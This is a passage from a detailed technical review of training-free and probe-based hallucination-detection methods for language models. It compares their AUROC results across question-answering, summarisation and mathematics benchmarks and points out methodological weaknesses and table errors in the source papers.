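|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 7,983 | 0.641 | 0.687 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| SQuAD | 5,928 | 0.575 | 0.701 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.740 | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA | 9,960 | 0.836 | 0.834 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

EigenScore clearly leads when the model reads a passage, leads slightly on Natural Questions and does not lead on TriviaQA. Perplexity, which needs no extra samples, ranks first on TriviaQA with all three models. Chen and colleagues point out that most TriviaQA answers are one or two words long, so averaging the token probabilities already works well.

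The main table applies feature clipping to EigenScore but not to the other methods, which makes EigenScore's lead look bigger than it might otherwise be. Clipping raises EigenScore's results by 0.006 to 0.012 and helps lexical similarity slightly more, by up to 0.018. With both methods clipped, EigenScore's lead over lexical similarity on CoQA falls from 0.056 to 0.038.

The labelling rule also affects EigenScore's lead over lexical similarity. When Chen and colleagues label CoQA answers with ROUGE-L instead, the lead is 0.042 if a correct answer must score above 0.7, 0.030 at their usual threshold of 0.5, and only 0.006 at the more common 0.3.

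Clipping also helps less with confident errors than its purpose suggests. When asked which team has won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered the Detroit Red Wings in every sample, but the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. The EigenScore was −2.63, far below the cut-off of −1.74 and identical to the score for a question the model answered correctly every time. The printed eigenvalues reproduce these scores only with base-10 logarithms. The choice of base doesn't affect rankings, but the cut-off would be wrong for scores computed with natural logarithms. Results also depend on how the clipping limits are set. Taking them from the current question's samples alone gave 0.781 on CoQA, worse than the 0.793 without clipping.

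Chen and colleagues compare EigenScore with semantic entropy only in an appendix, on CoQA, where EigenScore scores between 0.712 and 0.728 on the three models and semantic entropy between 0.631 and 0.653. They copied the semantic entropy figures from another paper, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same answers and labels. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that EigenScore performs better, and Janiak and colleagues later found the opposite ranking when they switched to a language model as judge.

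Chen and colleagues tuned EigenScore's layer, token and sampling settings on CoQA. With LLaMA-7B, the middle layers did much better than the first or last ones, and the last token did better than an average over all tokens. They kept the same choices for every other dataset, so tuning on CoQA can't explain the lead on SQuAD. The effect of these choices does suggest that the different settings used by Aiersilan and by Li and colleagues weakened EigenScore.

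### Single-pass scores on FAVA-Annotation

The main test for both the hidden score and D-Score is FAVA-Annotation, a set of language-model passages in which people marked the errors. Sriramanan and colleagues counted a passage as hallucinated if it contained any marked error, and used 167 passages with errors and 167 without. Three models read the same passages, so this is a supplied-answer test. Raimondi and colleagues used the same dataset and models for D-Score, and their percentages are consistent with the same number of passages.

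| Score | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.532 | 0.532 | 0.540 |
| Windowed entropy | 0.569 | 0.569 | 0.552 |
| Hidden score | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| D-Score | 0.629 | 0.670 | 0.639 |
| Attention score | 0.723 | 0.682 | 0.717 |

Windowed entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token and takes the highest average over any short stretch of text.

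D-Score beats the hidden score on all three models but loses to the attention score on all three. The D-Score paper's tables leave out the attention score, though they reprint the other results of Sriramanan and colleagues. The omission is defensible if the aim is to find the best statistic of hidden states. For a reader who wants a detector, however, the attention score is the obvious alternative, since it also needs only one pass and no training.

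The perplexity and entropy results for Llama-2 and Llama-3 are identical, and it is very unlikely that both sets are correct. The models have different vocabularies, yet their AUROC, accuracy and share of hallucinations caught at a 5% false-alarm rate all match to two decimal places of a percentage. One column is presumably a copying error, which Raimondi and colleagues repeat.

Sriramanan and colleagues also ran two sampling methods here. With Llama-2, EigenScore reached 0.590 and SelfCheckGPT 0.501. EigenScore was 0.006 above the hidden score, a gap too small to be meaningful on 334 passages. Its samples came from GPT-3, so it had the usual handicap of sampling methods in a supplied-answer test. The attention score beat EigenScore on these data, but that doesn't show it would beat EigenScore used as its designers intended.

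The gaps also change at a low false-alarm rate. With false alarms on 5% of the correct passages, the attention score on Llama-2 detects 25 of the 167 hallucinated ones, EigenScore detects 22 and the hidden score detects 20. The highest count on any of the three models is 41, for the attention score on Vicuna.

Both papers report results for each model's best layer, chosen using the test passages themselves. With 167 passages of each kind, a score that performs at chance has a standard error of 0.032, and the best of 32 independent scores of this kind would average about 0.565. Layers are far from independent, so the true inflation is smaller, and Sriramanan and colleagues found that the hidden score varies little from layer to layer. Still, the hidden score's results of 0.571 to 0.584 are only slightly above 0.565. The attention score exceeds 0.565 by more, although it varies more between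 layers.

Raimondi and colleagues recommend choosing D-Score's settings on validation data, but they didn't choose the layer that way, and they don't explain how they picked τ. A map of results for Llama-3 on FAVA-Annotation shows a broad region of settings that work about equally well, so the result there is less likely to depend on one lucky setting. The map can't show whether settings chosen on one dataset work on another.

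The two LLM-Check scores also differ in which types of error they detect better. On Llama-2, the hidden score does better than the attention score on invented facts (0.805 against 0.752) and wrong entities (0.679 against 0.646), but worse on wrong relations, subjective claims and unverifiable claims. These subsets contain 50 to 374 passages, and the best layer was picked separately for each. The entity subset is larger than the whole main test, so its "correct" passages probably include some with other kinds of error.

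Raimondi and colleagues' explanation of D-Score implies that it should work best on errors the model can recognise. To test this, they asked each model whether each passage contained a hallucination and, of the hallucinated passages, kept only those it flagged. D-Score rose from 0.670 to 0.725 on Llama-3 and from 0.639 to 0.655 on Vicuna, but stayed at about 0.63 on Llama-2. The hidden score rose almost as much on Llama-3, from 0.571 to 0.622. The simplest reading is that blatant errors are easier for any score to detect, so the results are consistent with the explanation but give it little support.

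### Summaries, biographies and planted errors

Both papers also use summaries from RAGTruth, a harder test in which annotators marked the statements that the source document does not support. When Llama-2-7B read summaries it had written itself, the hidden score reached 0.541, the attention score 0.542 and perplexity 0.537. The reported percentages imply a sample of 442 summaries, for which a score no better than guessing has a standard error of 0.028. None of these results is clearly better than guessing, even with the best layer.

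On summaries generated by four other models, with scores still computed using Llama-2-7B, the attention score averaged 0.583, the hidden score 0.572 and windowed entropy 0.546. Sriramanan and colleagues interpret the higher results on summaries from larger models as a sign that their method improves with model size. The highest result, 0.635 for the attention score on GPT-4's summaries, seems to be based on only 54 summaries, which is too few to support any trend.

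D-Score reached 0.573 with Llama-2, 0.615 with Llama-3 and 0.602 with Vicuna, while the hidden score reached 0.541, 0.550 and 0.519. The Llama-2 comparison is doubtful because the D-Score percentages are consistent with a test on 482 summaries, but the copied hidden-score figure is consistent with one on 442. For the other two models, both scores are consistent with the same 482 summaries. At a 5% false-alarm rate with Llama-3, the hidden score detected 15.8% of the hallucinated summaries and D-Score 12.9%. This result, from Raimondi and colleagues' table, contradicts their statement that D-Score improves every measure on every model.

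Length is a bigger concern. A summary counts as hallucinated if any part of it is unsupported, so longer summaries have more chances to be labelled hallucinated. Length can also raise the D-Score, so a word count might work as well as the D-Score on such data. Neither paper includes this comparison. Raimondi and colleagues leave tests on texts of similar length to future work.

Sriramanan and colleagues ran two further tests, and the best-scoring method changed again. One used the SelfCheckGPT data, which contain 1,908 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3, 1,392 of them with hallucinations. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flags that are correct over all hit rates. When Llama-2 processed the text, the attention score got 0.800 and SelfCheckGPT got 0.728.

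This is weak evidence against sampling, because SelfCheckGPT did no better than chance with Llama-2 as judge. On this measure a random ranking scores the share of hallucinated items, here 1,392/1,908 or 0.730. Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that the original method did well because GPT-3, or a similar model, both wrote the biographies and judged them. Llama-2 was evidently a poor judge. Llama-3 did a little better, at 0.751 against the attention score's 0.800. The paper gives no hidden-score result for these sentences.

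The last test uses 500 passages from FAVA's training data, half of them with errors planted by a language model, and puts reference documents in the prompt. The output scores did best on this test. With Llama-2, windowed entropy reached 0.770, the attention score 0.696 and the hidden score 0.514. A planted error may be an improbable word in an otherwise predictable sentence, which token entropy picks up.

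Across all these tests, the hidden score never has the highest AUROC on a whole dataset. LLM-Check's good reputation comes mostly from its attention score, so it is a mistake to cite the paper as evidence for the geometry of hidden states.

### What happens when topics mix

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested the hidden and attention scores on simple answers whose errors they controlled. Llama-3.1-8B read answers to multiplication problems, questions about the year of an event, and questions about how often a word appears in a list. To make a wrong answer, they added a number to the right one. These are the AUROCs for the largest errors, again at the best layer:

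| Score | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The drop in the last column comes from differences in scale between subjects. If right answers score 1.0 and wrong ones 1.2 in multiplication, and 2.0 and 2.2 in history, each subject alone has a perfect AUROC. When the subjects are mixed, a wrong multiplication answer ranks below a right history answer, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Yeats and colleagues found that these scores vary far more with subject than with correctness. The best layer also varies, from the last two layers for multiplication to the middle ones for history and counting. A general chatbot handles mixed subjects, so the last column is closer to real use than the others.

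In another test, they repeated the answer several times with a different number each time, so that the response contradicted itself. The hidden score's AUROC was 0.00 in each subject, so every self-contradicting response got a safer score than every correct one. Repeated sentences probably produce nearly parallel hidden states, which lower the determinant. Averaging over tokens evidently doesn't remove the effect of a text's form.

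Yeats and colleagues also propose a fix. They change the answer by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, compute the score for each version, and measure how far the original stands out from the other six. For the smallest errors, this raised the hidden score's AUROC across all three subjects combined from 0.56 to 0.96. The gain is large, but the method needs six more passes, the location of the answer token, and a set of plausible alternatives. Alternatives are easy to produce for numbers, and when the error is 1, 2 or 5, one of the six is the right answer. There is no obvious equivalent for a paragraph about a historical figure.

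### The path across layers

Chain-of-Embedding, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, looks at how hidden states change from one layer to the next. It averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at each layer, which gives one point per layer, and follows the path from the first point to the last. For each step it measures the length and the angle between the two vectors. The simpler version, CoE-R, divides these by the direct distance and angle between the two ends of the path, subtracts the relative angle from the relative length, and averages over all L steps:

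CoE-R = (1/L) · Σ (step length / direct length − step angle / direct angle)

For two steps with relative lengths of 0.8 and 0.6 and relative angles of 0.5 and 0.7, subtracting each angle from its length gives 0.3 and −0.1, which average to a score of 0.1. CoE-C treats each step as a complex number, with the length as its size and the angle as its direction, and takes the size of the average. The printed formula for CoE-C uses raw lengths, while the pseudocode divides them by the direct length, so anyone implementing it has to choose between the two. High values indicate correct answers, the opposite of the other scores. Both versions need only a single pass.

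The test covers four domains and seven models. Five of the models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the other two are Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B. The models wrote their own answers, reasoning step by step, and an answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the reference. The comparison includes ten other methods, none of which uses labels. The figures are averages over the seven models.

| Domain | Best rival | EigenScore | CoE-R | CoE-C |
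|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K, MATH) | 0.661 (token entropy) | 0.479 | 0.694 | 0.752 |
| Reasoning (CommonsenseQA, TheoremQA) | 0.552 (token entropy) | 0.519 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 0.561 (overlap of answers to varied prompts) | 0.525 | 0.637 | 0.639 |
| Reading (Belebele) | 0.593 (EigenScore) | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.650 |

This is the broadest of the original tests, and the gains are sizable. EigenScore performs near chance in three of the four domains. Wang and colleagues suspect that hidden states represent the meaning of mathematical text poorly. Another possible cause is that EigenScore uses only the last token of each sample, which may hold little information about a long worked solution.

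Chain-of-Embedding can fail too. On mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, its CoE-R variant gets 0.384, which means it tends to rank wrong answers as safer than right ones, while its CoE-C variant gets 0.772 on the same answers. Wang and colleagues prove that one unusually long step raises CoE-C by no more than it raises CoE-R, and they recommend CoE-C for its stability.

The method uses every layer, so there is no layer to choose. But Wang and colleagues determined whether larger or smaller lengths and angles indicate a correct answer by looking at Qwen2-7B's right and wrong answers on MATH, TheoremQA, MMLU and Belebele, which are also in the main test. The results for the other six models are a fairer check of that choice. As with D-Score, the comparison has no answer-length baseline, and a model may well write more when it is struggling with a problem. The ten methods used for comparison also don't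 include semantic entropy.

### Comparisons with trained classifiers

Chen and colleagues compared EigenScore with one supervised method, ITI (inference-time intervention), whose designers trained 1,024 small classifiers on a model's attention heads. On TruthfulQA, ITI's reported accuracy was 83.3%, higher than EigenScore's 76.7% with five example prompts, 79.5% with 20 and 81.3% with 50. Chen and colleagues took ITI's figure from its own paper, where it is the best result on the validation set, so it may overstate ITI's accuracy. EigenScore's accuracy may be overstated too, because they chose its cut-off to give the best balance of hits and false alarms, apparently on the test data.

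Sriramanan and colleagues trained their own classifiers on Llama-2's hidden states for FAVA-Annotation passages. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.558 at layer 20 and 0.565 at layer 30, compared with 0.723 for the attention score. They conclude that trained classifiers may not generalise across many kinds of error.

A shortage of training data seems at least as likely an explanation. The percentages fit a test set of 112 passages, which leaves at most a few hundred for training, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A score with no predictive value would have a standard error of 0.055 on a test set that size, so these classifiers had learned almost nothing. The attention score was measured on all 334 passages, using the best layer, rather than on the same 112. The results are some evidence that an attention score can beat a probe trained on too little data, but not that the hidden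 score can, because 0.584 and 0.565 are indistinguishable here.

Wang and colleagues compared Chain-of-Embedding with ITI and with the original MIND, whose training text came from Wikipedia, using Llama-3-8B:

| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 0.835 | 0.475 | 0.460 | 0.484 |
| MIND | 0.745 | 0.513 | 0.507 | 0.440 |
| CoE-R | 0.722 | 0.698 | 0.752 | 0.679 |
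| CoE-C | 0.747 | 0.712 | 0.750 | 0.605 |

ITI was trained on TruthfulQA and leads on that dataset by about 0.09, possibly in part because its training data included some of the test questions. Both classifiers are useless on the other three datasets, but they were trained to detect factual errors and had no mathematical errors in their training data. The most informative comparison would be a probe trained on labelled answers to mathematics problems, which the table doesn't include. The results therefore support Chain-of-Embedding for users who have no labels from their own domain, but don't settle whether users who have such labels should prefer it to a probe.

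Raimondi and colleagues did not compare D-Score with any supervised probe or sampling method, and they list probes, semantic entropy and attention-based scores as comparisons still to be made. The claim that D-Score outperforms the state of the art therefore means that it beat the hidden score, perplexity and two kinds of token entropy.

*Trust in One Round* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar-sounding method, but it uses a supervised probe, so it doesn't fill the gap in evidence on training-free scores. It computes 70 statistics of how hidden states move from token to token, then feeds them to decision trees trained on correctness labels. The hidden states come from BERT, a small older model that reads GPT-4o's answers, rather than from GPT-4o itself.

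Its results still give reason to doubt geometric scores. Even with labels, the 70 statistics alone scored 0.573 on FEVER, 0.460 on the scientific claims of SciFact and 0.543 on biographies. Adding them to an ordinary sentence embedding raised the score only from 0.682 to 0.683 on FEVER and from 0.683 to 0.686 on biographies. Shape statistics from GPT-4o, which wrote the answers, might do better, but Yang and colleagues did not have access to its hidden states. Their "semantic entropy" baseline uses only a single answer, so it doesn't test sampling-based uncertainty.

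### Opponents and tuned choices

The table lists the methods that each score was compared with in its original paper. "Tuned choices" are choices made after looking at results on data also used in the paper's tests.

| Score | Extra samples | Tuned choices | Sampling opponents | Probe opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 10 per question | Layer and token, on CoQA with one model | Lexical similarity and length-normalised entropy; SelfCheckGPT and copied semantic entropy figures on CoQA | ITI on TruthfulQA, with a copied figure; EigenScore lost |
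| Hidden score | None | Best layer for each model and dataset | EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT on FAVA-Annotation, with samples from GPT-3 | Classifiers with little training data; no clear difference |
| Attention score | None | Best layer for each model and dataset | The same, plus SelfCheckGPT on biographies | The same classifiers; the attention score won |
| CoE-R and CoE-C | None | Direction of the score, from one model on four datasets | EigenScore, length-normalised entropy, overlap of answers to varied prompts, and random dropout inside the model | ITI and MIND; behind ITI on TruthfulQA, ahead of both on mathematics and TheoremQA |
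| D-Score | None | Best layer for each model; choice of τ unexplained | None | None |

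## Results on question answering, by dataset and model family

The papers that introduced the training-free scores rarely compared them with a probe trained on many labelled answers from the same dataset. *OpenHalDet* makes this comparison for EigenScore on eight question-answering datasets, using answers written by the tested models. ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA are multiple choice. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA ask for free-form answers based on what the model learned in training. The other four supply text to read: SQuAD v2, where some questions have no answer in the passage; HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from several documents; CoQA, where the questions form a conversation; and HaluEval-QA. Li and colleagues trained and tested the probes on different answers from the same dataset, so these are in-distribution results.

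### The averages

The table shows AUROCs averaged over the eight datasets.

| Model | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.645 | 0.660 | 0.712 | 0.760 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 0.625 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.594 | 0.590 | 0.666 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.598 | 0.587 | 0.672 | 0.740 |

EigenScore and semantic entropy score within 0.015 of each other on all four models, and each leads on two. SAPLMA beats both on every model, by 0.10 to 0.22. Perplexity also beats both on every model, by 0.05 to 0.14. This is a more serious problem for the two methods than SAPLMA's lead, because perplexity needs neither labels nor extra answers.

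Choosing the score direction from the test labels helps the two sampling scores, while the altered implementations put them at a disadvantage. There is good evidence, discussed below, that something went wrong with semantic entropy.

Training on labels doesn't guarantee a good detector. The benchmark also includes ICR Probe, a small network trained on features that track how attention and hidden-state updates relate across layers. It averages only 0.58 to 0.61, below perplexity on all four models. SAPLMA is a fair representative of the good probes, but the label-trained version of MIND is steadier, with averages between 0.754 and 0.784, and beats SAPLMA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-14B.

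### Where the gap closes and where it is wide

EigenScore comes closest to SAPLMA on Llama-3.2-3B. Here are that model's results by dataset, starting with the smallest gap between the two:

| Dataset | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.827 |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.788 | 0.741 | 0.795 | 0.819 |
| CoQA | 0.651 | 0.616 | 0.711 | 0.708 |
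| HotpotQA | 0.703 | 0.628 | 0.640 | 0.775 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.680 | 0.637 | 0.708 | 0.807 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.518 | 0.665 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.502 | 0.655 | 0.721 | 0.705 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.558 | 0.752 |

The gap between supervised and training-free methods is only about 0.03 on TriviaQA and HaluEval-QA. It narrows to 0.011 on HaluEval-QA with Llama-3.3-70B, where EigenScore reaches 0.790 and SAPLMA 0.801. From these results alone, collecting labels would seem hardly worthwhile.

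But perplexity does at least as well as EigenScore in all three cases (0.803 on the 70B model). On the smaller model, so does lexical similarity, which only counts words shared among the same five samples (0.825 on TriviaQA and 0.789 on HaluEval-QA). The geometry of hidden states therefore doesn't explain why EigenScore comes close to the probe on these datasets, where almost any measure of uncertainty works. MIND also scores 0.860 and 0.866 on the two datasets with Llama-3.2-3B, so the gap to the best probe is 0.06 to 0.08.

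The near-tie on TriviaQA doesn't hold for other models either. With Llama-3.1-8B, EigenScore drops to 0.730 while SAPLMA rises to 0.917.

HotpotQA, with 996 test answers, is the only dataset in the table where EigenScore beats perplexity, and the margin is clear. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, EigenScore gets 0.557 and perplexity gets 0.643.

Sampling-based scores should do poorly on TruthfulQA because it contains many popular myths. EigenScore gets 0.517 on Llama-3.2-3B, 0.533 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.534 on Qwen3-8B. These results are indistinguishable from noise. With about 154 test answers, an uninformative score would average about 0.54 if its direction were chosen after seeing the results. EigenScore does slightly better on Qwen3-14B (0.605) and Llama-3.3-70B (0.590). SAPLMA scores between 0.751 and 0.857 on the five models. The small test set makes its exact value uncertain, but the 95% interval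 on Llama-3.2-3B, 0.676 to 0.820, is still well above EigenScore's 0.517.

On multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, EigenScore gets 0.502 to 0.530 with the four smaller models, which is no better than guessing. With Llama-3.1-8B, lexical similarity reaches 0.684 from the same samples that give EigenScore 0.509. So the model's chosen letters do vary more on questions it gets wrong, but the hidden states in this version of EigenScore don't reflect it. This may be because Li and colleagues take the vectors from the last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next token, and after any option letter the next token is usually the end of the answer. The middle layer that Chen and colleagues recommended might do better, but nobody has tested it on multiple choice.

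Semantic entropy has its own problem with option letters, because an entailment model can't sensibly judge whether "B" entails "C". For SelfCheckGPT, Li and colleagues replace the letter with the text of the option before calling the entailment model. They don't mention this step when they describe semantic entropy.

Perplexity is a strong baseline on multiple-choice questions. When the answer is a single letter, perplexity is one divided by the probability of that letter. It outperforms SAPLMA on both multiple-choice datasets with Llama-3.2-3B. On ARC-Challenge with Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity scores 0.811 and SAPLMA scores 0.682.

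These two datasets are also why EigenScore and semantic entropy have such similar averages. Without them, EigenScore's average is higher by 0.030 on Llama-3.2-3B and by 0.023 on Llama-3.1-8B, although the two methods remain level on Qwen3-8B.

Outside question answering, EigenScore sometimes beats SAPLMA. On mathematics with Qwen3-14B, it scores 0.820 against SAPLMA's 0.772. On code, it beats SAPLMA with three of the four smaller models, and with Llama-3.1-8B it has the highest score of any detector (0.721). The code results are fragile, however, because one of the two code datasets has only about 33 test answers, and EigenScore falls to 0.508 on it with Llama-3.3-70B.

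### Llama, Qwen and model size

All five detectors that use only the samples perform worse when the model changes from Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B, including EigenScore (0.645 to 0.620), semantic entropy (0.660 to 0.625) and lexical similarity (0.710 to 0.657). Perplexity, SAPLMA and both variants of SelfCheckGPT perform better. The entailment variant of SelfCheckGPT rises from 0.698 to 0.737, even though it uses the same samples as EigenScore.

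The samples from the larger model are still useful, but their value seems to depend on whether the score compares them with the answer under test, as SelfCheckGPT does and EigenScore doesn't. This explanation is a guess, because Li and colleagues don't report how often the main answer disagreed with the samples, but it fits the direction of every change in the two groups. It also suggests that anyone already generating samples could improve detection with little extra computation by comparing them with the answer.

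Perplexity is weaker on the Qwen models, at 0.666 and 0.672, and self-evaluation, another label-free method, does better. It prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct and computes a score from the probability of a "correct" verdict. Self-evaluation averages 0.769 on Qwen3-8B and 0.739 on Qwen3-14B, where SAPLMA gets 0.740. On the Llama models it gets 0.685 and 0.716, below perplexity. When no labels are available, self-evaluation is a better choice for a Qwen model than EigenScore or semantic entropy, and perplexity is the better starting point for a Llama model.

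Li and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B on five of the question-answering datasets: SQuAD v2, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA and TriviaQA. Averaging the same five for each Llama model gives a rough idea of what size does:

| Model | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.661 | 0.676 | 0.725 | 0.779 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.649 | 0.622 | 0.779 | 0.848 |
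| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.665 | 0.631 | 0.748 | 0.798 |

EigenScore's performance barely changes with model size, although the largest model has more than twenty times as many parameters as the smallest. SAPLMA, perplexity and the two sampling scores rank in the same order on every model. The probe does best on the middle model, so its performance doesn't steadily rise or fall with size. A larger model makes fewer mistakes, so a probe has fewer to learn from, and those that remain may be harder to detect. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the results don't show how the detectors would perform on a current frontier model.

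### Semantic entropy looks too low

On Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy averages 0.625 in *OpenHalDet*, far below the 0.760 that Janiak and colleagues found with the same model and judge. The datasets differ, but that may not explain the whole gap. Another obvious possible cause is the number of samples, since Li and colleagues drew five and Farquhar and colleagues drew ten.

In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects hallucinations with different numbers of sampled answers. They generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions per dataset, then computed semantic entropy from smaller sets of those answers. With Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the length-adjusted version scored 0.708 with two samples, 0.746 with three, 0.764 with four and 0.777 with five. Each extra sample helped less than the one before, so going from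 five to ten would probably add a few hundredths at most.

Their results with five samples can be compared with those of Li and colleagues for the same model, although the two studies used different versions of SQuAD. SVAMP is a set of short arithmetic word problems.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy, Li and colleagues | Semantic entropy, Ciosek and colleagues | Perplexity, Li and colleagues | Answer likelihood, Ciosek and colleagues |
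|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.831 | 0.614 |
| SQuAD | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.708 | 0.610 |
| SVAMP | 0.530 | 0.864 | 0.648 | 0.647 |

The two studies agree about semantic entropy on TriviaQA. On SVAMP their results differ by 0.33, but they use the same model and the same number of samples, so too few samples can't explain the gap. Answer length is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues prompt the model to reason step by step on mathematics, and an entailment model may well fail to classify two long, differently worded solutions as equivalent even when they end in the same number. If so, each sample forms its own group, and semantic entropy is high whether the answer is right or wrong.

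*OpenHalDet* appears not to adjust for length, which could further lower semantic entropy's performance. Ciosek and colleagues found that omitting the adjustment lowered performance by 0.014 to 0.042 with five samples from Llama-3.2-3B. The drop could be much larger on long worked solutions.

A harder problem is that the results in the last two columns conflict on whether sampling is useful at all. Li and colleagues find that perplexity outperforms semantic entropy on all three datasets. Ciosek and colleagues find that semantic entropy outperforms the likelihood of the answer in all twelve combinations of three models and four datasets, including the results shown here.

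Part of the disagreement may come from the baseline. Ciosek and colleagues use the log-likelihood of a whole answer, apparently without dividing by its length, so correct answers can look suspicious just because they are long. Perplexity avoids this problem. The labels may also contribute. Ciosek and colleagues count an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference (an F1 score) passes 0.5, a rule with the same weakness as ROUGE-L, whereas Li and colleagues use a language model as judge. Perplexity and the judge are the better choices, which favours the ranking in *OpenHalDet*. However, a version of semantic entropy that scores only 0.530 on SVAMP is a poor basis for ranking the method on any dataset.

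We therefore can't yet conclude that semantic entropy is worse than perplexity on question answering, but the SAPLMA probe's lead over semantic entropy looks more secure. If the true average for semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B were as high as Janiak and colleagues' 0.760, it would match perplexity in the benchmark but still trail SAPLMA by 0.05. Ciosek and colleagues also propose a better estimator, which treats the probabilities of the groups as unknown and averages over plausible values. With five samples, it raises the TriviaQA result from 0.777 to 0.792, which is too small a gain to change these comparisons.

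### Errors in the benchmark's tables

Several HaloScope results in *OpenHalDet* can't be right as printed. The AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B match to four digits on nine of the 17 datasets, six of them for question answering. The two models gave different answers and made different mistakes, so nine exact matches can't be a coincidence. Somebody probably copied results from one model to the other, and the tables don't show which ones are genuine.

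For Qwen3-8B, perplexity and length-normalised entropy have identical results on 13 of the 17 datasets. Length-normalised entropy should use the five samples, but Li and colleagues describe a fallback for when the samples' likelihoods are missing. Their code then uses the token probabilities of the main answer, which gives the same ranking as perplexity. This could explain the matches, but SAR, another sampling method in the benchmark, needs the same likelihoods and should return a constant score without them, and its results on those datasets look ordinary. Either the likelihoods were missing only for length-normalised entropy, or the matches have another cause. Either way, Qwen3-8B's length-normalised entropy results on those 13 datasets duplicate its perplexity results and provide no evidence about sampling.

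Another problem is that the HotpotQA results for Qwen3-8B seem to come from very few test answers. All the AUROCs are multiples of 1/128. AUROC is the share of pairs of a wrong and a right answer that a method ranks correctly, with ties counted as half, so this pattern suggests only 64 pairs, which eight wrong and eight right answers would produce. With Llama-3.2-3B, the same dataset has 996 test answers. SAPLMA's AUROC of 0.953 on HotpotQA is therefore very weak evidence of its performance, and it raises the probe's average for Qwen3-8B. Without HotpotQA, the Qwen3-8B averages are 0.788 for SAPLMA, 0.686 for perplexity, 0.600 for EigenScore and 0.591 for semantic entropy.

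The main ranking holds despite these errors, because it also appears on models and datasets without visible faults. But the errors make any single cell too unreliable to base a decision on.

### Two more datasets and twelve models

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an even larger gap with Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA reaches 0.75 on TruthfulQA and 0.91 on HaluBench. On the same datasets, EigenScore, which they list as INSIDE after the paper that introduced it, scores 0.59 and 0.50, SelfCheckGPT 0.56 and 0.54, and the average log-probability of the answer's tokens 0.51 and 0.56.

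As evidence that probes beat sampling, this adds little, since the model read supplied answers on TruthfulQA and most likely on HaluBench too.

Identical samples may not explain why EigenScore scores exactly 0.50 on four of the six collections. If the samples were identical, the classifier that Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on the variance of hidden states across samples would have had no variance to learn from, but it scores 0.82 on HaluBench. The two methods may have used different samples, or the EigenScore code may have a fault.

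EigenScore's 0.59 on TruthfulQA is also odd. The collection pairs 817 right answers with 817 wrong ones, so a score computed from the question alone should be near 0.50. The higher value suggests that the samples depended on the answer text in the prompt. *OpenHalDet* also reports 0.59 for EigenScore on TruthfulQA with the same 70B model, but there the model wrote its own answers, so the match is probably a coincidence.

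The probe results also call for some caution, because the scores for DRIFT (a probe on differences between layers) vary between two tables. In the main table, DRIFT scores 0.73 on TruthfulQA and 0.915 on HaluBench. In the table on transfer between collections, its scores when trained and tested on the same collection are 0.595 and 0.804. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain the difference, which is larger than most of the gaps between methods that they discuss.

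The more useful part of the study tests SAPLMA, SelfCheckGPT, DRIFT and a simpler variant of DRIFT that joins the layers' hidden states without taking differences, on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families.

| Method | TruthfulQA, mean | TruthfulQA, range | HaluBench, mean | HaluBench, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.706 | 0.634–0.874 | 0.879 | 0.792–0.935 |
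| DRIFT | 0.669 | 0.590–0.808 | 0.879 | 0.774–0.915 |
| DRIFT without differences | 0.718 | 0.649–0.817 | 0.883 | 0.788–0.928 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.539 | 0.495–0.571 | 0.557 | 0.462–0.679 |

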